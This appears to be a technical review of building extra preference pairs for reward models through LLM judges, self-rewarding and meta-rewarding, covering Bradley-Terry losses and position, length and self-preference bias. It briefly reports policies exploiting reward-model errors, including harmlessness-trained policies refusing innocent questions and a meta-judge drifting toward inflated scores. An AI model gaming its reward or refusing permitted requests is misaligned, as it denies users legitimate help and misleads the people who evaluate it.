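# Making extra preference pairs from a language model's own text to train reward models: judge ranking, reward-based selection and likelihood comparison

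## Reward models, preference pairs and where extra pairs come from

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers use these scores after pretraining to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions using reward models to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

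A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Human labels are the most trusted, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, note that most researchers cannot afford to hire labellers, that public datasets do not cover the responses a new model writes, and that collecting new data for every update of the reward model takes too long. A developer may therefore have only a small set of human-labelled pairs, called seed data, and want to add to it. A model can label the extra pairs, in which case the labels are called pseudo-labels. The developer can also use a rule of thumb, for instance that the answer with more upvotes on a forum wins, or that a large model's response beats a small one's. Both approaches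 produce pairs of readable text, which distinguishes text-space augmentation from methods that alter a model's internal numerical vectors, such as the one Tao, Du and Li (2025) propose in *Limited Preference Data?*.

Three datasets recur in this research, and *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gives their sizes. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, holds about 170,000 pairs of model-written dialogue replies, which human raters compared for helpfulness (roughly 70% of the set) or harmlessness (30%). TL;DR holds 64,000 pairs of model-written summaries of Reddit posts, also rated by people, and 129,000 posts with human-written summaries. UltraFeedback holds 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4. A reward model's score on UltraFeedback's test pairs therefore measures its agreement with GPT-4, whose ratings can differ from people's.

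### How a reward model learns from pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction. The developer starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses and adds one linear layer on top, which turns the model's last internal state into a single score. To connect scores with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

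$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

If a reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the rejected one 1, the gap is 1. The model therefore gives the recorded choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the largest changes for pairs the model currently gets wrong. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss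 as 2 and 1, and a reward has no natural zero.

This loss does not depend on who assigned the marks. Suppose the reward model already scores the truly better response 3 points higher. If the marks are correct, the loss is 0.05 and the pair barely changes the weights. If they are swapped, the loss is 3.05 and the pair pushes the weights strongly in the wrong direction. This is the basic risk in adding pseudo-labels.

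Once the reward model is trained, RLHF trains the policy to maximize average reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from a fixed reference model (normally the policy's starting point). This penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate.

### Training the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective just described. Its exact solution is a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term takes a great deal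 of work, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The result is a plain classification loss on the policy's own probabilities. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones and needs no sampling during training. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm normally used for it.

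Because DPO is convenient, many researchers have tested their pair-making methods only by using it to train a policy on the pairs. For example, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports how often its policies' answers win on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of chat responses. A better policy shows that the pairs were useful for training that policy, but not that they would also have improved a reward model.

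### From a prompt to a new pair

The methods share one pipeline. It starts with a prompt, often from an existing dataset whose labels are set aside. The policy generates two or more responses, sampled with enough randomness to differ; Pace and colleagues drew 64 per prompt. A labeller marks the preferred response, a filter removes doubtful pairs, and the remaining pairs are mixed with the seed data (half and half in Pace and colleagues' work). The reward model then trains on the mixture with the loss above.

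Responses are on-policy if they come from the same policy that the reward model will later score. Training on them gives the reward model examples of the kind of text it will score in use. Human-labelled datasets usually contain responses from other, older models. Chen and colleagues say they mix original and new pairs because the original pairs have good labels but off-policy text, while the new pairs have on-policy text but noisier labels.

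Some filters keep the clearest pairs, while others keep the hard ones. Pace and colleagues keep the pairs about which their labeller is most confident. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its developers collected about 109,000 labelled pairs, had the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B evaluate each one, and kept those on which its preference matched the original label. For a later round of reinforcement learning, they selected hard pairs by sampling eight judgements per pair from their own model and keeping the pairs it got right two to six times. They could do this because they had the original labels to check the judgements against. Without outside labels, a labeller is most likely to mislabel the pairs near the decision boundary.

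The methods differ most in the labeller. In an invented example, the prompt is "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" Response A is "No. In trials where neither parents nor children knew who got sugar, behaviour did not change." Response B is "Yes. Sugar gives children a burst of energy, so it is best to limit sweets before bedtime and to offer fruit, nuts or plain yoghurt instead."

An LLM judge is a language model that receives the prompt, both responses and some instructions on what to look for, and replies in words. If the instructions stress accuracy, and the judge knows the research, it picks A. A reward model gives each response a score and compares the two numbers. Suppose the people behind its seed data tended to like practical advice; it may then score B higher. Likelihood-based labelling asks for no opinion at all. It reads off how probable the language model finds each response,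 token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and takes the more probable one. Probabilities multiply along the text, so their logarithms add, and a longer response usually ends up with a lower total even if every word in it is predictable. Dividing by the number of tokens can therefore reverse the result. With made-up figures, and with A at 20 tokens and B at 30:

| Labeller | Response A | Response B | Winner |
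|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, told to value accuracy | "correct" | "repeats a myth" | A |
| Reward model score | 0.4 | 1.4 | B |
| Total log-probability | −34 | −42 | A |
| Log-probability per token | −1.7 | −1.4 | B |

The reward model scores B higher by 1, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer B. A filter with a 70% threshold would keep this pair, with the myth marked as the better answer. B also has the higher likelihood per token, but for a different reason: the belief is common and its phrasing is familiar. Agreement between two labellers is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

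Most of the named schemes are specific ways of doing this step. In self-rewarding, the policy judges its own responses. In self-evolved reward learning (SER), the reward model labels pairs and is retrained on those it labels with high confidence. West-of-N pairs the highest-scoring of N responses with the lowest-scoring.

### Three ways to measure success

The easiest test to run is accuracy on held-out human pairs, which is the share of pairs kept out of training in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) measures this on 1,024 test pairs, but these come from UltraFeedback, so their labels are from GPT-4 rather than people. Random guessing gets 50%. Malik and colleagues make the test harder by setting one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25%.

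Best-of-N quality comes closer to actual use. The policy writes N responses to each test prompt, the reward model picks one, and an independent rater evaluates the pick. Pace and colleagues used N = 64 and had GPT-4 and a separately trained rater compare the pick with an ordinary response. Tao and colleagues used N = 16 and scored the picks with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement. Scoring with a gold model is quick and repeatable, but it overrates reward models that share the gold model's biases.

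The most direct but most expensive test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and rate the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the choice of algorithm, the network, the compute and other settings among the other things that affect the result, and calls the process "inherently expensive and noisy".

These measures often give conflicting results. In one comparison on TL;DR, Pace and colleagues added pairs that set the top-scored response against a random one. Accuracy on human pairs fell from 70.9% to 69.5%, which on its own would have suggested that the new pairs were harmful, but the win rate of the best-of-64 picks rose from 85.2% to 87.0%. They suggest, plausibly, that the new pairs taught the reward model about the policy's own writing, whereas the human pairs in the test set are off-policy. The differences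 are small, however, and come from a single set-up with 11-billion-parameter T5 models.

Across many reward models, accuracy nevertheless correlates strongly with best-of-N performance. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and scores on their accuracy test. Accuracy was much less closely related to the performance of trained policies. They ran PPO with 17 reward models on Tulu 3 8B, an open model from 2024 that started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that performed about equally well, near the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. Some of the most accurate reward models failed to improve the policy at all when they were built on a different base model from the policy's. *Rethinking Reward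 Model Evaluation* (2024) had earlier reported only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs them to be spread out. Reward variance measures this spread over the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If one reward model scores two equally likely responses 0.8 apart, the variance is 0.16; if another scores them 0.01 apart, it is 0.000025. Even when both models rank the pair correctly, the lower bound on training time is about nineteen times higher for the second, other things being equal.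 The proof assumes exact gradients, which nobody has in practice, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with it. The same reward model can also give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. This might partly explain why a mismatch of base models hurts, but Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Training also pushes a policy toward outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and a fixed test set may not include such outputs. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained heavily for harmlessness on HH-RLHF began to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, but a separate reward model held out for evaluation penalised them.

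The more convincing studies therefore report more than one measure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, reports their agreement with human judgement on a private test set, because most public benchmarks use machine-generated labels. It also reports that policies trained with these models did better than those trained with a baseline reward model.

### Why any gain needs an explanation

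Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the seed data and uses it to label new responses. Let $P$ stand for what people prefer, $D$ for the seed data, $M$ for the pretrained language model from which everything else descends, and $L$ for the new pseudo-labels. The labels depend on $P$ only by way of $D$ and $M$; the rest is chance in the sampling. It follows that

$$I(P;\, D, M, L) = I(P;\, D, M),$$

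where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. However many pseudo-labels the developer adds, the right-hand side stays put. A human label is different, because a person who reads the two answers about sugar may disagree with everything in $D$.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) raise the same puzzle about models that train on their own outputs after judging them. Pace and colleagues nevertheless report that their self-labelled pairs helped about as much as a similar number of new human pairs.

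The puzzle applies in full only when the labeller has no separate source of information about preferences. A stronger outside judge's labels reflect what it learned in training, including the preferences of the people who labelled its data, and a reward model that improves after training on those labels may simply be copying them. In the main text-space comparisons of Tao and colleagues, for example, a separate, well-trained reward model did the labelling, so a gain there is unsurprising and gives little evidence of what a model can do with its own labels.

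Huang and colleagues describe hidden knowledge as the leading hypothesis for why training on self-labelled data can help. Under this hypothesis, the model already has information that its ordinary outputs fail to use, and extra training makes that information easier to reach. Checking an answer is often easier than writing one, so a model may judge answers better than it writes them. That would explain a gain without any new information, but only where the model's judgments match what people prefer. A model that is wrong in the same way every time will not catch the error by checking its own answers. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for policies that learn from problems they generated themselves.

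## A language model as judge of its own responses

A developer can write a description of a good answer and have a language model use it to compare any number of response pairs. Early work used a separate model as the judge and trained a reward model on its judgments. In self-rewarding, which followed in 2024, the policy judges its own responses. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that both approaches use the judge's probability that one response is better than another in place of the probability that people would prefer it. The quality of the labels therefore depends on how closely the two probabilities match.

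### Labels from a separate judge

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant trained with human labels for helpfulness and machine labels for harmlessness. The judge was a pretrained language model. Its prompt contained a conversation, a written principle, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B) as continuations, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the results as the label. If (A) had a probability of 0.42 and (B) 0.18, the label would be 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

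A reward model can learn from such soft labels directly. If $p$ is the judge's probability that the first response is better, and $\Delta$ is the first response's reward minus the second's, the loss for the pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For $p = 0.7$, that is a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and once the reward model reaches it, training on the pair no longer widens the gap. With a hard label ($p = 1$), the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening it. In the 2022 experiments, soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

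The judge's probabilities were less well calibrated when it reasoned in writing first, because it usually picked a winner in its reasoning and then gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The researchers restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to 0.41. Without this limit, the trained policies gave more extreme responses. The researchers also wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single principle.

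The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained on human labels alone. With too much training, however, the policies became overly harsh or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to hostile prompts.

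Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, replaced all the human labels. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Their judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest version of a 2023 Google model. The prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", and they computed the label from the relative probabilities the judge gave the tokens "1" and "2". In one variant, the judge first wrote out its reasoning, which they added to the prompt before computing the probabilities. They trained some reward models on these labels and others on the original human labels, then tested both kinds on held-out pairs labeled by humans.

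| Task | Judge's agreement with human labels | Accuracy of reward model trained on judge's labels | Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The first column's figure for summaries is slightly high, because Lee and colleagues calculated it only on pairs about which the human labellers were confident. On all three tasks, the judge's labels produced a less accurate reward model than human labels did. However, human raters preferred the policy trained with the judge's labels to the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. For harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with the judge's labels, against 76%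 from the one trained with human labels.

Lee and colleagues came closer to augmentation when they trained a reward model for summaries on human and machine labels together. Adding the machine labels brought no visible gain. The resulting policy beat the supervised baseline (the policy before reinforcement learning) 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues point out that machine labels are cheap enough to collect in much larger numbers, which might change the result, but they did not test this.

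A judge's agreement with human preferences can differ widely between kinds of prompt, even when the average is high. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that machine labels matched human preferences well on some categories of open-ended prompts and had notable deficiencies on others. A developer whose seed data cover several categories can check the judge's agreement on each before using it to label new pairs.

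Larger judges also agreed with people more often. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% with PaLM 2 L, 73.8% with a smaller version and 62.7% with the smallest, which was the same size as the policy. A reward model trained on the smallest judge's labels reached only 66.4% accuracy, yet the policy trained with that reward model still beat the supervised baseline 68% of the time. This suggested that a policy might learn something even from a judge no stronger than itself.

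### Self-rewarding, step by step

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a single model, Llama 2 70B, both to answer prompts and to judge the answers. As examples of how to answer, they took 3,200 highly ranked replies from Open Assistant, a public dataset of prompts with replies that people wrote and ranked. They also needed examples of how to judge, but the human rankings came without scores or written reasons. So they had a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 replies write evaluations, and kept those whose scores put the replies in the same order as the human ranking. Many of the evaluations gave a score of 4 out of 5, so they discarded some of these to even out the distribution, which left 1,630 judging examples. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1.

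From then on, each round had the same five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, reads eight example prompts and writes new ones. Filters remove near-duplicates and prompts of unsuitable length.
2. The current model samples four responses to each new prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of 5 with a short justification. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
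4. The response with the highest average becomes the preferred one and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs, which turned it into M2. M2 produced 6,942 pairs, which turned it into M3.

The scoring prompt in step 3 is additive. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, comprehensive and well organised in the style of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being perfectly tailored to the question and showing expert knowledge. The criteria don't explicitly include factual accuracy, so in the earlier example about sugar and hyperactivity, the longer response that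 repeats the myth could score as high as the correct one, or higher.

The wording of the judging prompt greatly affected the model's accuracy. Before any training on judging examples, the model ordered 65.1% of human-ranked pairs correctly with the additive five-point prompt. With another five-point prompt, which described each score as a separate quality level, it ordered only 26.6% correctly, well below chance.

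Yuan and colleagues did not train a separate reward model. They used their 10,906 pairs directly for DPO, and the "reward model" they report improving is the policy itself, prompted to act as a judge. They did not test whether the same pairs would improve a separate reward model.

### Three rounds of results

The next table shows separately how well the model answers and how well it judges. GPT-4 evaluates its answers on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions. The other two rows compare its judgments with human rankings, showing how often its scores put two replies in the same order as the human ranking and how closely its whole ranking follows the human one. The baseline is the model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 replies.

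| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

The model became much better at answering prompts, and a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, rated by members of the research team, also found an improvement. These gains required preference pairs. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on 11,254 responses that had received a perfect score, without any rejected responses, the model did no better than the baseline.

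The gains in judging are harder to credit to self-rewarding. Agreement on pairs rose by 13.6 points between the baseline and M1, before the model had trained on any of its own pairs. This increase came from training on judging examples filtered with human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds added 3.0 points. The test set had 541 replies, with an average of 2.85 per prompt, so it contained about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, and 3 points correspond to about 15 pairs. The improvement may still be real, since the rank correlation also rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following and improves as the model gets better at following instructions in general.

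The human rankings also helped the loop produce usable preference pairs. In a version without the judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. The two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting policies were much weaker.

### Training the judge as well

In self-rewarding, the pairs teach the model to answer, and any improvement in judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs that teach it to judge. The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same kind of judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the response whose 11 scores varied most. The model then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing the judgments of that response two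 at a time and choosing the one that followed the scoring rules more accurately. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each judgment, and made a preference pair from the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments. They then used DPO to train the model on the judgment pairs and response pairs together.

Four rounds of meta-rewarding raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%, while ordinary self-rewarding with the same safeguards against long answers reached 35.5%. The gains in judging were less lasting. Agreement with human rankings on Open Assistant was 62.8% for the original model, 57.7% after the first round, 66.6% after the second and 63.0% after the fourth. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they attribute the later decline to a growing difference between the model's own responses and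 the human-written ones in the test. But the advantage over ordinary self-rewarding also disappeared on text like the model's own. When each model picked the best and worst of seven responses from the original Llama, GPT-4 agreed with 64.50% of the choices after four rounds of meta-rewarding and 64.44% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

The meta-judge became biased toward high scores. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher score in 63% of cases at first and in 98% one round later. The model therefore learned to give high scores, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

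Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided this problem by building pairs in which they already knew which response was probably better. They took 20,582 human-written prompts that called for reasoning and had a language model answer each one. The model then wrote a related but different prompt and answered that too. The second answer may be just as well written, but it answers a different question, so it becomes the rejected response to the original prompt. For example, if the original prompt is "Does sugar make children hyperactive?", the rejected response might be a sound answer to "Does caffeine make children hyperactive?"

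The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then compared the two responses up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The researchers kept one judgment with the right verdict for each pair and dropped the pair if there was none. They fine-tuned the original Llama on these judgments, used the improved judge to produce new ones, and repeated the process for five rounds. Another model, Mixtral, wrote the judgments in the first round.

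On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same Llama trained as a judge with human labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,000 annotated examples, reached 85.6%. A conventional reward model trained from the same Llama on the same labels reached 88.8%, so the synthetic pairs roughly matched human labels on this test. On MT-Bench answers, however, the judge's agreement with human verdicts rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. This may be because the judge mostly learns from the synthetic pairs to notice when a response misses the question, which helps less when two chatbot answers both address the question and differ in subtler ways.

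In this design, new information could come from the researchers' rule that an answer to the wrong question is worse. The rule applies regardless of the judge's initial assessment. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, similarly notes that methods of this kind remove labelled preferences from different parts of the process, but many keep some supervised training at the start, prompts written by people, or a judging format designed by people.

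### Mathematics, one step at a time

Self-rewarding did not help with mathematics in the original experiments. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, attribute this to the judging of whole solutions. A long solution can contain one wrong step among many right ones, which makes it hard to score out of 5. GPT-4o's agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step. This test changed both the amount of text judged and the method of judging, so it does not show which change helped more.

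The method works through each problem step by step. The model proposes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs, and counts how many comparisons each one wins. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If every candidate has the same number of wins, the model goes back one step. DPO training then uses these pairs, in which both steps follow from the same problem and earlier steps.

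Zhang and colleagues relied heavily on other models and an existing dataset to train the initial judge. They trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps, and used it to find pairs of good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then judged each pair in both orders, and they kept the judgments that were the same in both orders and agreed with the first model. After fine-tuning on these judgments, a 7-billion-parameter judge picked the better step in 92.8% of test pairs and a 72-billion-parameter judge did so in 95.6%. Three rounds of self-rewarding left these figures almost unchanged, at 92.2% and 95.6%.

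With step-by-step judging, the policies' average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one. With whole-solution judging, the smaller model rose from 51.9% to 53.1% and the larger one fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. These averages give two very small benchmarks the same weight as the others. Judging by the increments in their scores, AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, and about four fifths of the larger model's gain comes from solving eight more problems on those two tests. The smaller model's results on MATH, a much larger benchmark, are firmer evidence. Its accuracy there rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with step-by-step judging and from 69.0% to 70.2% without it.

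### Scoring one response or comparing two

Scoring responses one at a time is simple, and sorting the scores gives a best and a worst response, but the scores are coarse. A judge that scores in whole numbers from 0 to 5, and tends to give 4, will often give two responses the same score. Averaging three scores allows steps of a third of a point, but a single stray score can then decide which response is preferred, as when one gets 4, 4 and 4 and another gets 4, 5 and 4. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists ties among the main weaknesses of the five-point scale and uses 11 judgments per response to separate them.

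Lee and colleagues got a finer score from one judgment by asking the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a score of 7.4. They used this score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without training a reward model. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge. Likelihood methods that compute a score from the probability of the single word "Yes" also use the probabilities behind an answer.

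Comparing responses makes the judge look for a difference, so it works better than scoring when two good responses would both get a 4. It also avoids scores bunching at the top of a scale. But the order in which the judge sees the responses can influence its verdict. Comparing every pair also takes many more calls to the judge as the number of responses grows, and the verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Counting wins, as Zhang and colleagues do, still gives a ranking, though all the responses tie if the circle is perfect.

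Combining several samples from the same judge helped in some studies but not in others. In *Constitutional AI*, averaging over five samples of written reasoning improved accuracy slightly. Wang and colleagues gained 0.4 points on RewardBench from a majority vote over 32 judgments. But when Lee and colleagues averaged over several samples of reasoning, agreement with people fell.

### Position bias

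Position bias is the tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L did so for 18% of pairs, the middle-sized version for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first response, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. These models date from 2023, but the results vary so much within one family that it makes sense to repeat the test on any new judge.

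The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. Take the two responses about sugar again, A (correct) and B (the myth), with invented probabilities:

| Order in the prompt | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Verdict | Probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | 0.80 |
| B first, A second | 0.65 | 0.35 | B | 0.35 |
| Average of both orders | | | A, narrowly | 0.575 |

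The verdict flips because the judge's bias towards the first position is stronger than its preference for A. In log-odds, A has an advantage of 1.39 in the first row and a disadvantage of 0.62 in the second. Half the sum of the two, 0.38, is the judge's real preference for A, and the remaining 1.00 is the effect of position. A developer who asked only once would have recorded whichever response came first as the clear winner. Using the average probability as a soft label gives the reward model a target gap of only 0.30 in favour of A. A stricter developer would drop the pair, as Zhang and colleagues did with such pairs when they prepared their judging examples.

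Results from Wang and colleagues show roughly what dropping such pairs achieves. On human-rated HelpSteer2 pairs, their final judge was right 71.0% of the time on average over the two orders, but right in both orders for only 60.6% of pairs. Its verdict therefore flipped for about 21% of pairs, and it was right on about 77% of the rest. Dropping the unstable pairs would have made the labels nearly 6 points more accurate but removed a fifth of the data. By the same calculation, the original Llama's verdict flipped for 18% of pairs, so training had made the judge more accurate but not less sensitive to order.

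Swapping the order of the responses works less well when the bias is very strong. A judge that almost always picks the second response gives nearly 50% to each after averaging, which leaves little to learn from. A more elaborate correction also fell short in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The researchers had the meta-judge compare judgments in both orders and gave less weight to wins in the position that won more often. The meta-judge's measured position bias still rose from 48% to 88% for judgments with equal scores, and the researchers say this held back further progress in the third round.

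### Length bias

A judge has length bias if it favours longer responses more than their content deserves. This bias often shows up indirectly, as a policy whose responses keep getting longer. Over the rounds of Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average length of answers to AlpacaEval prompts rose from 1,092 to 2,552. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but GPT-4, which rated the answers, may also favour length, so the rise in win rate probably overstates the improvement.

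People also tend to favor longer responses. In Lee and colleagues' work on summaries, human labels rewarded length about as much as the judge's labels did. Summaries averaged 164 characters from the policy trained with machine labels and 161 from the one trained with human labels, compared with 132 from the supervised baseline. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59% for the machine-label policy and from 73% to 61% for the human-label policy.

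Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step method produced an odd version of this effect. On MATH problems, the larger model's average step length grew from 61 to 97 over the rounds, while the number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5. Multiplying the two suggests that whole solutions stayed about the same length. The judge compared only single steps, and Zhang and colleagues think its preferences contributed to the longer steps.

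One remedy is to treat responses with nearly equal scores as equally good and choose between them by length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does this with a setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Any response that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min}$$

counts as a top response, where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt, and the shortest top response becomes the preferred one. The rejected response is the longest among those near the bottom. If the scores run from 3.0 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the threshold is 4.62. A response with 1,400 characters and a score of 4.7 would then beat one with 2,300 characters and a score of 4.8.

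The researchers tested several settings in the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding:

| Length control | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\rho = 0$) | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Removing pairs by a 2,500-character limit | 1,982 | 33.3% | 32.9% |

The method clearly shortens responses. It has a small effect on quality, changing the corrected win rate by about one point, and it lowers the uncorrected win rate by up to four points. Simply removing long responses did worse on both counts. These figures are for policies trained with DPO. The same pairs should also give a reward model fewer examples in which the longer response wins, but the experiment did not train a reward model.

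### Self-preference

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own text, or text from a closely related model, above text of equal quality from elsewhere. In self-rewarding, all the responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a fixed bonus for the model's own text would raise every score equally and leave the choice of pair unchanged. A bonus that was larger for responses more typical of the model's style would distort the choice. A fixed bonus would also distort it if a developer mixed the policy's responses with text from people or other models, because the judge would then tend to prefer the policy's responses.

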